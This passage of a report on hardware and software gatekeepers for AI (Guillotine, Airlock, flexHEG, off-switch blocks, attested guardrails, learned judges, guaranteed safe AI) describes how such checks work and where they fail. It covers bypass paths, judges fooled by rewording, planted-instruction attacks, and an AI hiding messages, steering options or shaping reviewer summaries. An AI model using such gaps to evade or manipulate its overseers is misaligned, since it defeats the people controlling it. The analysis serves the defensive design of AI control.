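GPUs also complicate the design, because they do most of the computation when a large model runs. Guillotine treats them as devices behind ports, so the hypervisor would have to check every exchange between them and the model cores. The hypervisor has a private connection to the model cores' memory, but the paper describes no such connection to the GPUs' own memory, which holds much of the model's working state.

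A large model also runs on many GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, according to the technology reseller WWT, GPUs in the same rack exchange data over links that bypass the security processor, which mainly controls Ethernet traffic between racks. Engineers could draw the boundary around a whole rack and check only what leaves it. The gate would still control the model's outputs, but it couldn't inspect most of the model's internal state.

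### What engineers have built since

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with a similar structure. It uses two confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves large enough to hold a whole operating system. One contains the agent and its tools, and the other contains the supervisor. The processor and its firmware isolate the two virtual machines from each other and from the computer's main operating system.

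When the agent opens a network connection, the request passes through memory that only these two virtual machines can access. The supervisor checks the destination against the user's policy, opens the connection itself and relays the data. The agent holds only fake passwords, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in approved requests. An optional ledger outside the device records each new encrypted web connection before it opens, so that someone who later takes over the supervisor can't erase that record.

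Airlock's two virtual machines share a processor, so Airlock can't rule out every side channel. It also leaves the model outside the gate. In the tests, the agent used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. Airlock limited what the agent could do on the user's computer but had no control over the machines that ran the model. Guillotine would confine those machines.

NVIDIA's Sentry, launched in September 2026, is closer to Guillotine because it uses separate hardware. NVIDIA (2026) says agents run on one processor, and Sentry runs on another that controls their only path to the model. Sentry decrypts the traffic, checks it against rules and inspects the agents' memory from outside. The company says it can contain an agent within milliseconds. For now, this is a vendor's account of its own product. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, notes that in 2025 security researchers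 found a critical flaw in other NVIDIA software that let programs escape from their containers.

*Governed MCP* shows how hard it is for a software gate to cover everything. The paper counts 59 paths by which a program could act on its system. Its gate checks 43 of them, and it lists six as still open. The paper recommends a hypervisor for anyone who faces a skilled attacker.

### What the checking costs

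Several groups measured how much different kinds of isolation slow an agent down. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) relies on rules in the ordinary Linux kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026) puts a second kernel between the agent and the real one. *AgenTEE* (2026) runs an agent and a small model in separate confidential virtual machines on one device.

| System | Isolation | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
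| Wang and Zheng | Rules in the Linux kernel | About 5 milliseconds at start-up |
| *Caging the Agents* | Second kernel in software | 20–40% on reading files in sequence |
| *AgenTEE* | Confidential virtual machines | Under 5.15% per query, compared with ordinary processes |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | Confidential virtual machines with a supervisor | 7% per task |

Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each, and the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The work on the local computer took 33% longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model, which hid much of the delay. The ledger added another 3.6 seconds per task. For large transfers, the connection between the agent and the supervisor carried 51–70% less data per second than an ordinary one. These figures are approximate because no processor with the required security features was on sale, so the researchers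 used a small board that imitates those features in software.

None of these results shows how much Guillotine would slow a model down. A slow gate matters less for an agent, which has to wait for the model anyway, but Guillotine would put the gate between the model and its GPUs, where any delay slows the model. *AgenTEE* did isolate the model, but its larger model had only about a billion parameters.

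### Compared with a gate at the actuator

If a model on a Guillotine machine sent a command for sixty bar to the pump, whose limit is six, the hypervisor would receive a network message. To block it, the hypervisor would have to identify the destination as a pump and have that pump's pressure limit. The box on the pump's cable already has the limit, but if the model emailed a forged order to a supplier, the email would never pass through that box. It would pass through Guillotine's hypervisor, though the detector would still have to recognise the forgery.

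The box needs sound code, correct rules, accurate sensors and a pump with no second cable that bypasses the box. Guillotine needs its special chips, its hypervisor and drivers, and its detector all to work as designed, and it needs at least three of the seven administrators to resist the model's persuasion. It can't protect anyone from a copy of the model running on an ordinary server, so Mickens and colleagues want the law to require dangerous models to run on machines like Guillotine.

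A plant could use both gates, so a model would have to get past each of them to damage the pump. This helps most if the gates have little in common. If both ran the same kernel or accepted the same type of digital signature, a single flaw could open both.

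## Could AI chips refuse to run a model without its gatekeeper?

The box on the pump's cable and the Guillotine machine constrain only the operators who install them. An operator can leave out a gatekeeper that is slow or expensive, and an operator with something to hide has a strong incentive to do so. Several proposals would therefore design AI chips to run a powerful model only together with its gatekeeper, so anyone who wanted to use the chip for such a model would have to accept the gatekeeper too. Some of the necessary components already exist, but those that would make the gatekeeper compulsory are mostly still designs on paper.

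### A second processor in a sealed case

The broadest proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two additions to an AI chip. A "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and everything outside it, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. The scheme depends on the enclosure resisting tampering, so if someone tries to break in, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secret keys and, in some versions, permanently disables the chip.

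Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list what the guarantee processor could measure:

- the chip's memory, which holds the model's parameters and intermediate results
- the instructions that the chip receives
- the traffic between this chip and others
- counters that record how many operations the chip has performed
- power use, which is hard to fake without altering the hardware

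In their preferred design, the guarantee processor controls the only path by which data and instructions enter the chip, an arrangement they call an interlock. The processor can hold back an instruction that breaks a rule, and it can recompute a random sample of the chip's results to check that the chip did what its operator declared. It would also encrypt data leaving the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic between chips would take about 3% of the computing power of an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, compared with about 11% for encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory. The lower overhead is one reason to put the interlock at the network connection. Another is that data centres can already replace the network card with one from a different manufacturer.

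Even a simple rule, such as a limit on the total number of operations used to train a model, takes careful bookkeeping. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the chips instead pass along a log with a separate entry for each chip, 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. When two logs disagree about a chip, the higher figure counts. A log for a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

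A developer could still split one large training run into several smaller ones, loading the result of each into the next as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the interlock would have to delay unexplained data, perhaps for months, or accept it only after an auditor had confirmed its origin.

### Who sets the rules, and who can stop the chips

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, its built-in software. The processor accepts new firmware only if *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it, as with the M-of-N signatures for the car's rules. Those parties could range from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. A major change could need more signatures than a small adjustment to a limit, and an update can change who has to sign the next one.

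Signatures block unapproved rules, but they don't make an owner install approved ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore add a licence that expires. Each licence specifies the oldest firmware version still allowed, and the chip stops working if the licence expires or the chip's firmware is too old. The licence can arrive by any channel, including a one-way link that lets no data out, so the chip needs no internet connection. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

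Because a flexHEG licence expires, the signers can stop the chips by refusing to renew it. They have no such power over the car, which keeps driving under its old rules if they refuse to sign new ones. When renewal needs *k* of *n* signatures, any *n* − *k* + 1 signers can block it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers three states with a majority rule. No state can shut the system down alone, but any two can, and they could use the threat to make demands of the third.

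Letting any one state renew licences on its own would remove that threat, but after all three agreed on stricter rules, one of them might secretly renew the old firmware for its own data centres. One possible remedy is to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and never signs two conflicting versions. The details of such a system are still a research question.

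A chip could also fall back on a "baseline ruleset" when its licence expires. It would still run small computations, or ones that the signers had permanently approved, so nobody could use the licence to take away all of an owner's computing. But owners can be sure of that protection only if the signers can't change the baseline, and then the signers can't force anyone to fix a flaw in it.

### How the original idea became more modest

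The concept came from David Dalrymple, then a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the early plans were ambitious. The flexHEG *Memo* (2024) required that even sophisticated physical tampering be unable to bypass the check without ruining the chip. Every instruction would have to pass through a compliance processor before the AI chip could load it. The scheme would make chip registries and human inspections unnecessary, and the *Memo* set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

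The *Memo* also listed the idea of encrypting a model's parameters so that only flexHEG chips could use them, possibly under specific rules. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), also from August 2024, explained that a chip might have to enforce certain safeguards before it could decrypt the model. It also mentioned a demonstration then under way, using off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $5,000 per unit. The demonstration was a starting point for other researchers and did not aim to meet all the security requirements.

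In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) proposed dividing control of the chip between its owner and a governing authority. The owner should be able to trust that no future update will let anyone secretly read or alter the owner's data. The authority should decide only which computations may run, and only through published policies. It could change these policies as often as every ten minutes to respond to emergencies. It could also permanently give up the power to make certain kinds of rules.

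The April 2025 reports drop part of this vision, although Dalrymple co-authored the overview. Petrie and colleagues give several reasons. A chip can't measure malicious intent, so the authorities will need some information from outside it. Nobody could justify fully trusting the hardware before it was in wide use, so early versions will probably need physical inspections. Inspectors would need to know who owns each chip and where it is. Permanently banning rules that make chips report to the authorities would require a precise definition of such reporting and an error-free bottom layer of firmware.

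The reports therefore treat a flexHEG that only verifies, without blocking anything, as a serious alternative. That version would be easier for states to accept, but it would let an operator run a model without its gatekeeper and face the consequences later.

The timetable has also slipped. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary chips at the frontier of AI once a manufacturer started work, which means between 2030 and 2034 if work starts in December 2026. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster but easier to undo. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from a US think tank, proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype for industry to develop further.

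### Thousands of locks on one chip

A guarantee processor gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" through the AI chip. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on the data's address. If even a few blocks stop working, the chip produces wrong results.

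Each block works only while it has a usage allowance, which it gets from signed licences. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The chip powers on, and every block starts with an allowance of zero.
2. A block generates a random number, say 4817. The real number would have 128 bits, or up to 39 digits.
3. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to whoever authorises the chip's use, such as a regulator.
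4. If the authoriser approves, it signs 4817 with its secret key. The signature is the licence.
5. The block checks the licence with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is genuine and matches 4817, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops until it receives another licence.

For the next licence, the block generates a new number, say 9302. If an owner saves the old licence and sends it in again, the block rejects it because the signature, though genuine, is for 4817 rather than 9302. The same check stops a licence for one chip from working on another.

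Replay would succeed only if a block happened to generate a number that had already appeared on a licence. Petrie considers a million chips with a thousand blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years. That comes to about 3.7 trillion old licences, and the chance that a new 128-bit number matches one of them is

$$\frac{3.7 \times 10^{12}}{2^{128}} \approx 10^{-26}$$

Petrie's own figure is ten times higher because of a slip in the multiplication, which makes no practical difference.

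Each block needs up to 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The paper describes a design and not a working chip.

Signing the licences would be a bigger job. In Petrie's example, the authoriser issues two billion a day, or about 23,000 every second. The secret key would be in constant use, whereas an official who signs rules for cars can keep the signing terminal offline and switched off most of the time. A thief who copied the key could license any chip that accepted it. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate in using the keys, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

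The main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, the family that came under suspicion in December 2026. The public key and the checking method are built into the circuit, so no update could repair these blocks if someone learned to forge the signatures. Petrie proposes mixing several types of block on each chip. Some would use other signature schemes, some would share a secret key with the authoriser, and some would use no cryptography beyond a long list of secret bits. A forger would then have to defeat every type, because any blocks still locked would spoil the computation.

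The allowance is also measured in operations, not days, so an owner could leave a licensed chip idle with the power on and use the remaining allowance after the authoriser had stopped issuing licences. The authoriser can't cancel the allowance remotely, because the owner could shield the chip from any stop signal. Smaller allowances would limit the problem but require more frequent licences.

A licence permits a certain number of operations, whatever they compute, so the authoriser can use licences to enforce a gatekeeper only if it knows what software the chip is running.

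### Proving which filter ran

Attested inference can supply that information by attesting to the software that produced an answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a version for agents in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). It lets a user check that an answer went through a particular safety filter, or guardrail, without seeing the developer's private agent.

The developer puts the filter inside a public program $f$, which passes all of the agent's inputs and outputs through it. An enclave loads $f$ and records a fingerprint of its code, $m$. When a user sends a message $x$ and the agent produces a response $r$, the program computes a second fingerprint:

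$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$$

The hardware then signs a document containing $m$ and $d$. The user checks the signature, computes the fingerprints of the public code and of the message and response, and checks that they equal $m$ and $d$ respectively. $m$ won't match if the developer has changed a line of the filter, and $d$ won't match if the developer has replaced the response after filtering. In 210 trials, Jin and colleagues tried both kinds of cheating and also altered the signed document, and the checks caught every attempt.

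The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that can use tools and answer messages on services such as Telegram. Jin and colleagues ran it with two filters, one for harmful content and one for factual errors, and compared an Amazon enclave with an ordinary server.

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content filter | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the response (content test) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
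| Fact-checking filter | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing the response (factual test) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, although these four figures average 30%. The percentages are rough because the times varied widely between messages. Producing the signed document took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The enclave needed a server costing 19 cents an hour, about 18.5 times as much as an ordinary server that could run the agent, mainly because everything inside the enclave has to fit in memory.

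The proof does not establish which models ran, because the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the model behind the harmful-content filter both ran on outside servers. The signed document shows which program called them, but the user has to trust the companies that answered. To prove which model ran, the operator would have to run the model inside the protected hardware and include its parameters in the fingerprint. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described NVIDIA's technology for this as an early release that worked on only one server at a time.

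The fingerprint also doesn't cover the developer's agent, because the enclave loads the agent later. If the public program had a flaw that let the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent could skip the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to add only text prompts, which can't run as code.

Attestation alone leaves a developer free to run the agent without a gatekeeper and offer no proof. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding pressure by renewing a chip's licence only after auditors have received evidence that its use followed the rules. An operator who left out the gatekeeper would then lose the next licence, but the chip would keep running until the current one expired. The scheme would therefore penalise operators for leaving out the gatekeeper without preventing them from doing so.

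The evidence would also have to account for all of the chip's time, because proof that the gatekeeper checked a thousand messages doesn't rule out that the chip processed another thousand without it. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring that signed receipts for every job, together with idle time, add up to the chips' full capacity.

### From arithmetic to a fraudulent email

Suppose a company's agent emails customers about unpaid bills. The chip running the model does the same kind of arithmetic, multiplying large tables of numbers, whether the bills are real or invented. In a harder example from Petrie and colleagues, a search for security flaws in a computer system can involve the same computation whether the person behind it wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

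So a rule on the chip can't forbid fraud directly, but it can require the model to run inside a particular program, and that program can contain a gatekeeper that checks the email before it is sent. Several things must all be in place for this to work, and by late 2026 some were further along than others.

| Link in the chain | State | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| The chip loads only firmware that its manufacturer has signed | Available | Secure boot |
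| The chip stops without a current licence | Proposed | Petrie's security blocks |
| The chip runs a large model only inside an approved program | Proposed | The flexHEG guarantee processor |
| Hardware proves that the program includes the gatekeeper | Prototyped | Jin and colleagues' enclave |
| The model's parameters are readable only inside protected hardware | Prototyped | The Future of Life Institute's demonstration on Intel processors |
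| The gatekeeper checks each action before it takes effect | Prototyped | The car's controller; Airlock |

The prototypes don't yet form a complete system. Airlock and the enclave from Jin and colleagues both leave the main model on someone else's servers, and the car's controller has no effect on the chip that runs the AI.

The third link is the hardest because secure boot checks a chip's firmware, but not the programs that people later run on it. AI developers constantly write new programs, so research would become very slow if officials had to sign each one. If officials instead signed a general tool such as Python, anyone could use it to run a model without the gatekeeper.

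Petrie and colleagues suggest sorting computations by size. Small groups of chips could run anything. Officials could sign popular models, together with their safeguards, as safe to run on any number of chips. Other large computations would need a licence. A business that only used a popular model might never have to apply for one, while a company training a new model would. However, a permanent approval would stay valid even if someone later discovered that the model was dangerous.

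If the developer encrypts the model's parameters, the chip does not have to recognise unapproved programs. It receives the decryption key only if it proves that it is running the approved program, which contains the gatekeeper, and no other program can read the parameters. IFP proposes exporting models in this form, tied to chips that enforce the models' safeguards. Encryption is probably the most practical way to join the two levels, because the developer can impose it without controlling everything else the chip does. However, it works only if the parameters stay secret, so it cannot restrict open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

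After the text leaves the chip, the company's own computer, which sends the emails and makes the payments, could also alter a command that the gatekeeper had approved. The guarantee processor could prevent this by signing each approved command, if the mail server or the bank rejected any command without a valid signature. The pump's box could apply the same rule. But signatures can't stop a person from reading the model's answer on a screen and typing it into another computer.

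Even a complete chain would guarantee only that the gatekeeper runs. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the harmful-content filter missed 46% of the unsafe examples. Chips that enforced that filter perfectly would still let those examples through.

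## What can a gatekeeper judge, and what would it let through?

A gate that nobody can break or bypass still needs a way to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. This is fairly easy for the car's steering, because the rule depends only on speed and steering angle. It is much harder for an agent that writes code, sends messages and buys things, because a harmful action can look the same as a harmless one, as when a $900 payment settles a forged bill instead of a real one.

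### Harm that one action doesn't reveal

Harm can build up over a series of permitted steps. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that makes payments for its owner. Suppose the owner allows at most 1,000 dollars per recipient per day. A gate that checks each payment separately will pass five payments of 300 dollars to the same person. To enforce the limit, the gate has to remember the total already paid, *s*, and test each new payment, *v*:

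$$s + v \le 1000$$

It then blocks the fourth payment. But the agent could still send 900 dollars to each of ten people, so the owner also needs an overall limit. A harmful sequence can also involve different tools, as when an agent reads a customer list and later emails a file to a stranger. *From Intent to Execution Grant* describes FORGE, a system whose rules can refer to earlier steps and to the actions of several agents, though someone still has to anticipate each harmful pattern.

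False data can also mislead a correct rule. If the car's speed sensor reads 20 kilometres an hour when the car is doing 100, the gate will permit a turn that is far too sharp. Using several sensors helps. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 readings, and they fail independently, both fail together once in a million (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2024). But failures aren't always independent, since the same low sun can blind two cameras at once. Software gates have a similar weakness. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't simply assert that a customer qualifies for a refund. The gate will still make mistakes if the customer database is wrong.

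Sometimes the harm depends on what a person does with an answer. An explanation of a drug's lethal dose could help a nurse or a poisoner, and the gate cannot distinguish the two cases because it has only the text. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and deception out of their proof, which covers only rules about the action, its details and the state of the system.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time and people can read it, so it is the best way to judge anything they can define precisely. Ray proves that, given accurate information, a gate can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes recognisable at some definite step, before the action takes effect. A daily spending limit meets this condition, but a rule that every payment must eventually receive a confirmation doesn't, because the gate can't determine in advance whether the confirmation will come and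 can't recall the payment later. The owner would have to require the confirmation before the gate releases the payment.

The rule language also affects how fully software can analyse the rules. Ray shows that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always tell whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Spending limits need only counters that go up, and software can completely analyse rules that use only these counters, given some further restrictions.

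Code is harder to judge because a gate may have to approve a whole program before it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproved when the paper was written. The paper proves that no rulebook with machine-checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. If programs have a time limit, a checker can decide whether they are safe within it, but in the worst case checking a program takes about as long as running it to the limit.

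Most programs are easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones whose status was known. But when the test programs were written to defeat a particular checker, every checker that took a shortcut failed. If the AI may be hostile, the gatekeeper has to be designed for programs written to defeat it.

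A gatekeeper can approve only programs of a simple, recognisably safe form. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the Linux kernel, works this way and rejects some safe programs. A gatekeeper can also let the program run and check each action as it happens, as the box on the pump's cable does. Pérez-Acle's theorem doesn't limit that box, because the box never has to predict what the program will do next.

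### Learned classifiers

No short rule can decide whether an email contains private information or whether an invoice looks forged, but a learned classifier, a neural network trained on examples, can make an estimate. Guillotine's black-box detector would probably need one. The classifier gives each action a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the gate blocks the action. A stricter setting catches more harmful actions but blocks more harmless ones too.

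Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them malicious. With thresholds meant to miss at most 5% of the malicious ones, every judge blocked everything. The small sample explains this better than the judges' quality does, because the method needs at least 19 malicious examples to support a 5% limit and Ray had only 17 or 18 for setting each threshold. With a 10% limit, Gemma 2, a small Google model, missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.

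Those judges had little context, and the same action can be acceptable in one context and risky in another. In another test, Ray showed judges 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted data. A model with 3 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 56% of pairs, barely better than guessing, while a model with 7 billion did so in 97%. A capable judge can therefore do much better when it knows where an instruction came from. But when Ray altered the text that the judges read, without changing the request itself, the share of malicious requests missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

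Ray also ran an agent 949 times on tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict gate cut this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A milder gate blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction small enough that it could be due to chance.

### When almost every action is harmless

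When harm is rare, even a much better judge can block far more harmless actions than harmful ones. Suppose an agent service takes 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its judge catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |

About one blocked action in 1,000 is harmful. If people spend two minutes reviewing each block, the work takes 334 hours a day, which would require about 42 full-time reviewers. Each would see a harmful action roughly once every four working days. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, so careful reading would be hard to sustain.

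The operator also has a strong reason to loosen the gate. Customers complain about the 10,000 wrong blocks every day, whereas the harm that gets through may take months to discover. Suppose a looser setting wrongly blocks only 0.1% of harmless actions but catches only 80% of harmful ones. Wrong blocks fall to 1,000 a day, and the harmful actions that get through rise from one every ten days to two a day. The same pressure can affect how engineers handle faults. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes fixed-rule checks that, to avoid wrong blocks, let an action through if the check crashes. That may be reasonable for a customer-service agent, but on the pump it would let harmful actions through whenever the check crashed.

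The judge would have to block only about one in 100,000 harmless actions, while still catching 99% of harmful ones, for half its blocks to be justified. It may be easier to give the judge fewer actions to check. Suppose fixed rules could release 990,000 of the million actions because they can't cause serious harm, and all 10 harmful actions were among the remaining 10,000. A judge that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions would then wrongly block about 100, which one person could review in an afternoon. This depends on the fixed rules correctly identifying low-risk actions.

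The 99% figure also describes a single attempt. If each harmful attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Attempts by the same agent are unlikely to be independent, and an agent that learns from each refusal could do better than this.

### Proof against a model of the world

A gate could judge actions by their predicted consequences rather than their appearance. This approach, which Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes what could happen after each action, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the action leads only to acceptable outcomes or puts an upper limit on the probability of an unacceptable one.

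For the pump, the specification might be that the pressure stays below 6 bar. The world model could give a limit instead of an exact prediction, such as that opening a certain valve raises the pressure by at most 0.5 bar before the next check. At 5.2 bar, the pressure can reach 5.7 at most, so the gate lets the AI open the valve. At 5.6 bar, it could reach 6.1, so the gate refuses, even if the true figure would probably have been 5.8. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't. The guarantee holds as long as the 0.5 bar limit is correct.

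In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for relying on proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so a small trusted program can check an untrusted AI's work. However intelligent the AI is, it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. In the most ambitious version of their proposal, the world model would be based on the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to require immense computation.

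Pérez-Acle's theorem shows that, for programs in general, every fixed method of checking proofs fails to certify some safe programs. This contradicts some supporters' claim that any safe system must have a proof of its safety. The gate can still work by refusing anything that arrives without a proof, but the AI then has to propose actions simple enough to prove safe.

### The dispute over the physical world

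The main objection is to the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from, and that nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but they had no guarantee that the lander would land safely.

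*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can be cautious instead of exact, as with the pump. It adds that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a simpler system when the two diverge. One critic replied in a comment that models can't feasibly be both cautious in this way and useful, and that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. But it does suggest that the term "guaranteed safe" overstates what the method can deliver.

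Dalrymple and colleagues show how quickly doubts about the model add up. If the model has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a confidence of at least

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the chance of no errors is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000. A guarantee that covers a few steps is therefore much easier to defend than one that covers many.

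Biology shows how far apart the two sides are. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one such proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The defence suggests a narrower question, whether any of a virus's proteins could let it enter a human cell. A gate could reject everything that might have such a protein, including some useful gene therapies. The defence concedes that even this is beyond current abilities.

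Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but a model inside an AI is of little use to a gatekeeper unless people can read it and have reason to trust it.

Specifications are also difficult to write. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require defining harm and modelling what each reader might do with the advice. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would mean extracting its beliefs reliably. The defence agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Another critic, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone could model human psychology well enough to rule out manipulation.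 The defence's closest answer is to limit what the AI can communicate, by having the gate accept only an answer that is provably the single correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it couldn't hide a message in its wording, but few everyday tasks have only one correct answer.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple set out to build such a gatekeeper through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, the original aim was to show advanced AI doing valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified gatekeepers.

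The programme has since moved away from that aim. In November 2025 it dropped a plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for the training went to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

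By December 2026, the programme was focused on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency had cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and was spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure, including work on containing AI agents and on the code in Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027. Its tools could make a gate's software more trustworthy, which would address the weakness in the car's controller, but they would do less to help the gate judge an email or a purchase.

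### Alternatives to a plain block

A gate that can only allow or block has to stop every doubtful action. Other responses can reduce the cost of a false alarm.

**Safe substitution** replaces the action, as the car's module does when it reduces a steering angle. Ray shows that substitution doesn't let a gate enforce any additional rules, but it can let more useful work continue. The replacement has to be safe in the current situation, and one way to ensure this is to keep a simple backup controller ready. The gate lets the AI run the pump as long as the backup could still bring the pressure down, and switches to the backup before that stops being true. The gate then has to check only a few steps ahead, but there is no obvious equivalent of the backup controller for sending an email.

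**Delay** suits actions where waiting does little harm. A gate could hold a large payment for a day, so that the account holder can cancel it and later events can reveal a pattern. This helps only if someone looks at the payment during that day. Delay is harmful when a car is about to hit a wall.

**Referral** passes the decision to a person. *Agentao* (2026) describes a system that can allow an action, deny it or ask a person. Some of its prohibitions apply before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission can't override them. In *NOMOS*, an approval covers one attempt. If an approved payment fails, the agent has to ask again, which keeps it from using an old approval for something different. Every extra request adds to the reviewers' workload.

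Even simply blocking an action affects what the agent does next. Like the car's module, *NOMOS* tells the agent which rule it broke, and the agent can then try again. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without the strict gate, and 34 attacks succeeded only without it, while 5 succeeded only with it. For the milder gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but a blocked agent can end up in a situation the designers didn't test.

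### Choices made before the gate

A gate on final actions may come too late if the AI has already decided which options people see. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) makes this argument about regulated fields such as finance. Suppose an AI adviser is allowed to recommend any of twenty approved funds but shows a customer only the three with the highest fees. The customer picks one, and the gate passes the purchase because the fund is on the approved list. A stricter check on the purchase wouldn't help, since nothing is wrong with the purchase itself.

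The proposed remedy is to take the selection away from the AI. A separate program generates the options, fixed procedures outside the AI's control narrow them down, and "no action" is always a possible result. In simulated financial cases, this stopped the AI from fully determining the outcome, though some options still came up more often than others. The threat model does not cover an AI that manipulates the person making the decision.

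The argument matters little for the pump, where the limit is six bar whichever options the AI considered, but it matters a great deal for referral. If the AI writes the summary that a reviewer reads, it can leave out the fact that would have led the reviewer to refuse. The gate should therefore show the reviewer the exact action, with supporting facts it got from a source other than the AI.

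## Does training make a system respect the gatekeeper or work around it?

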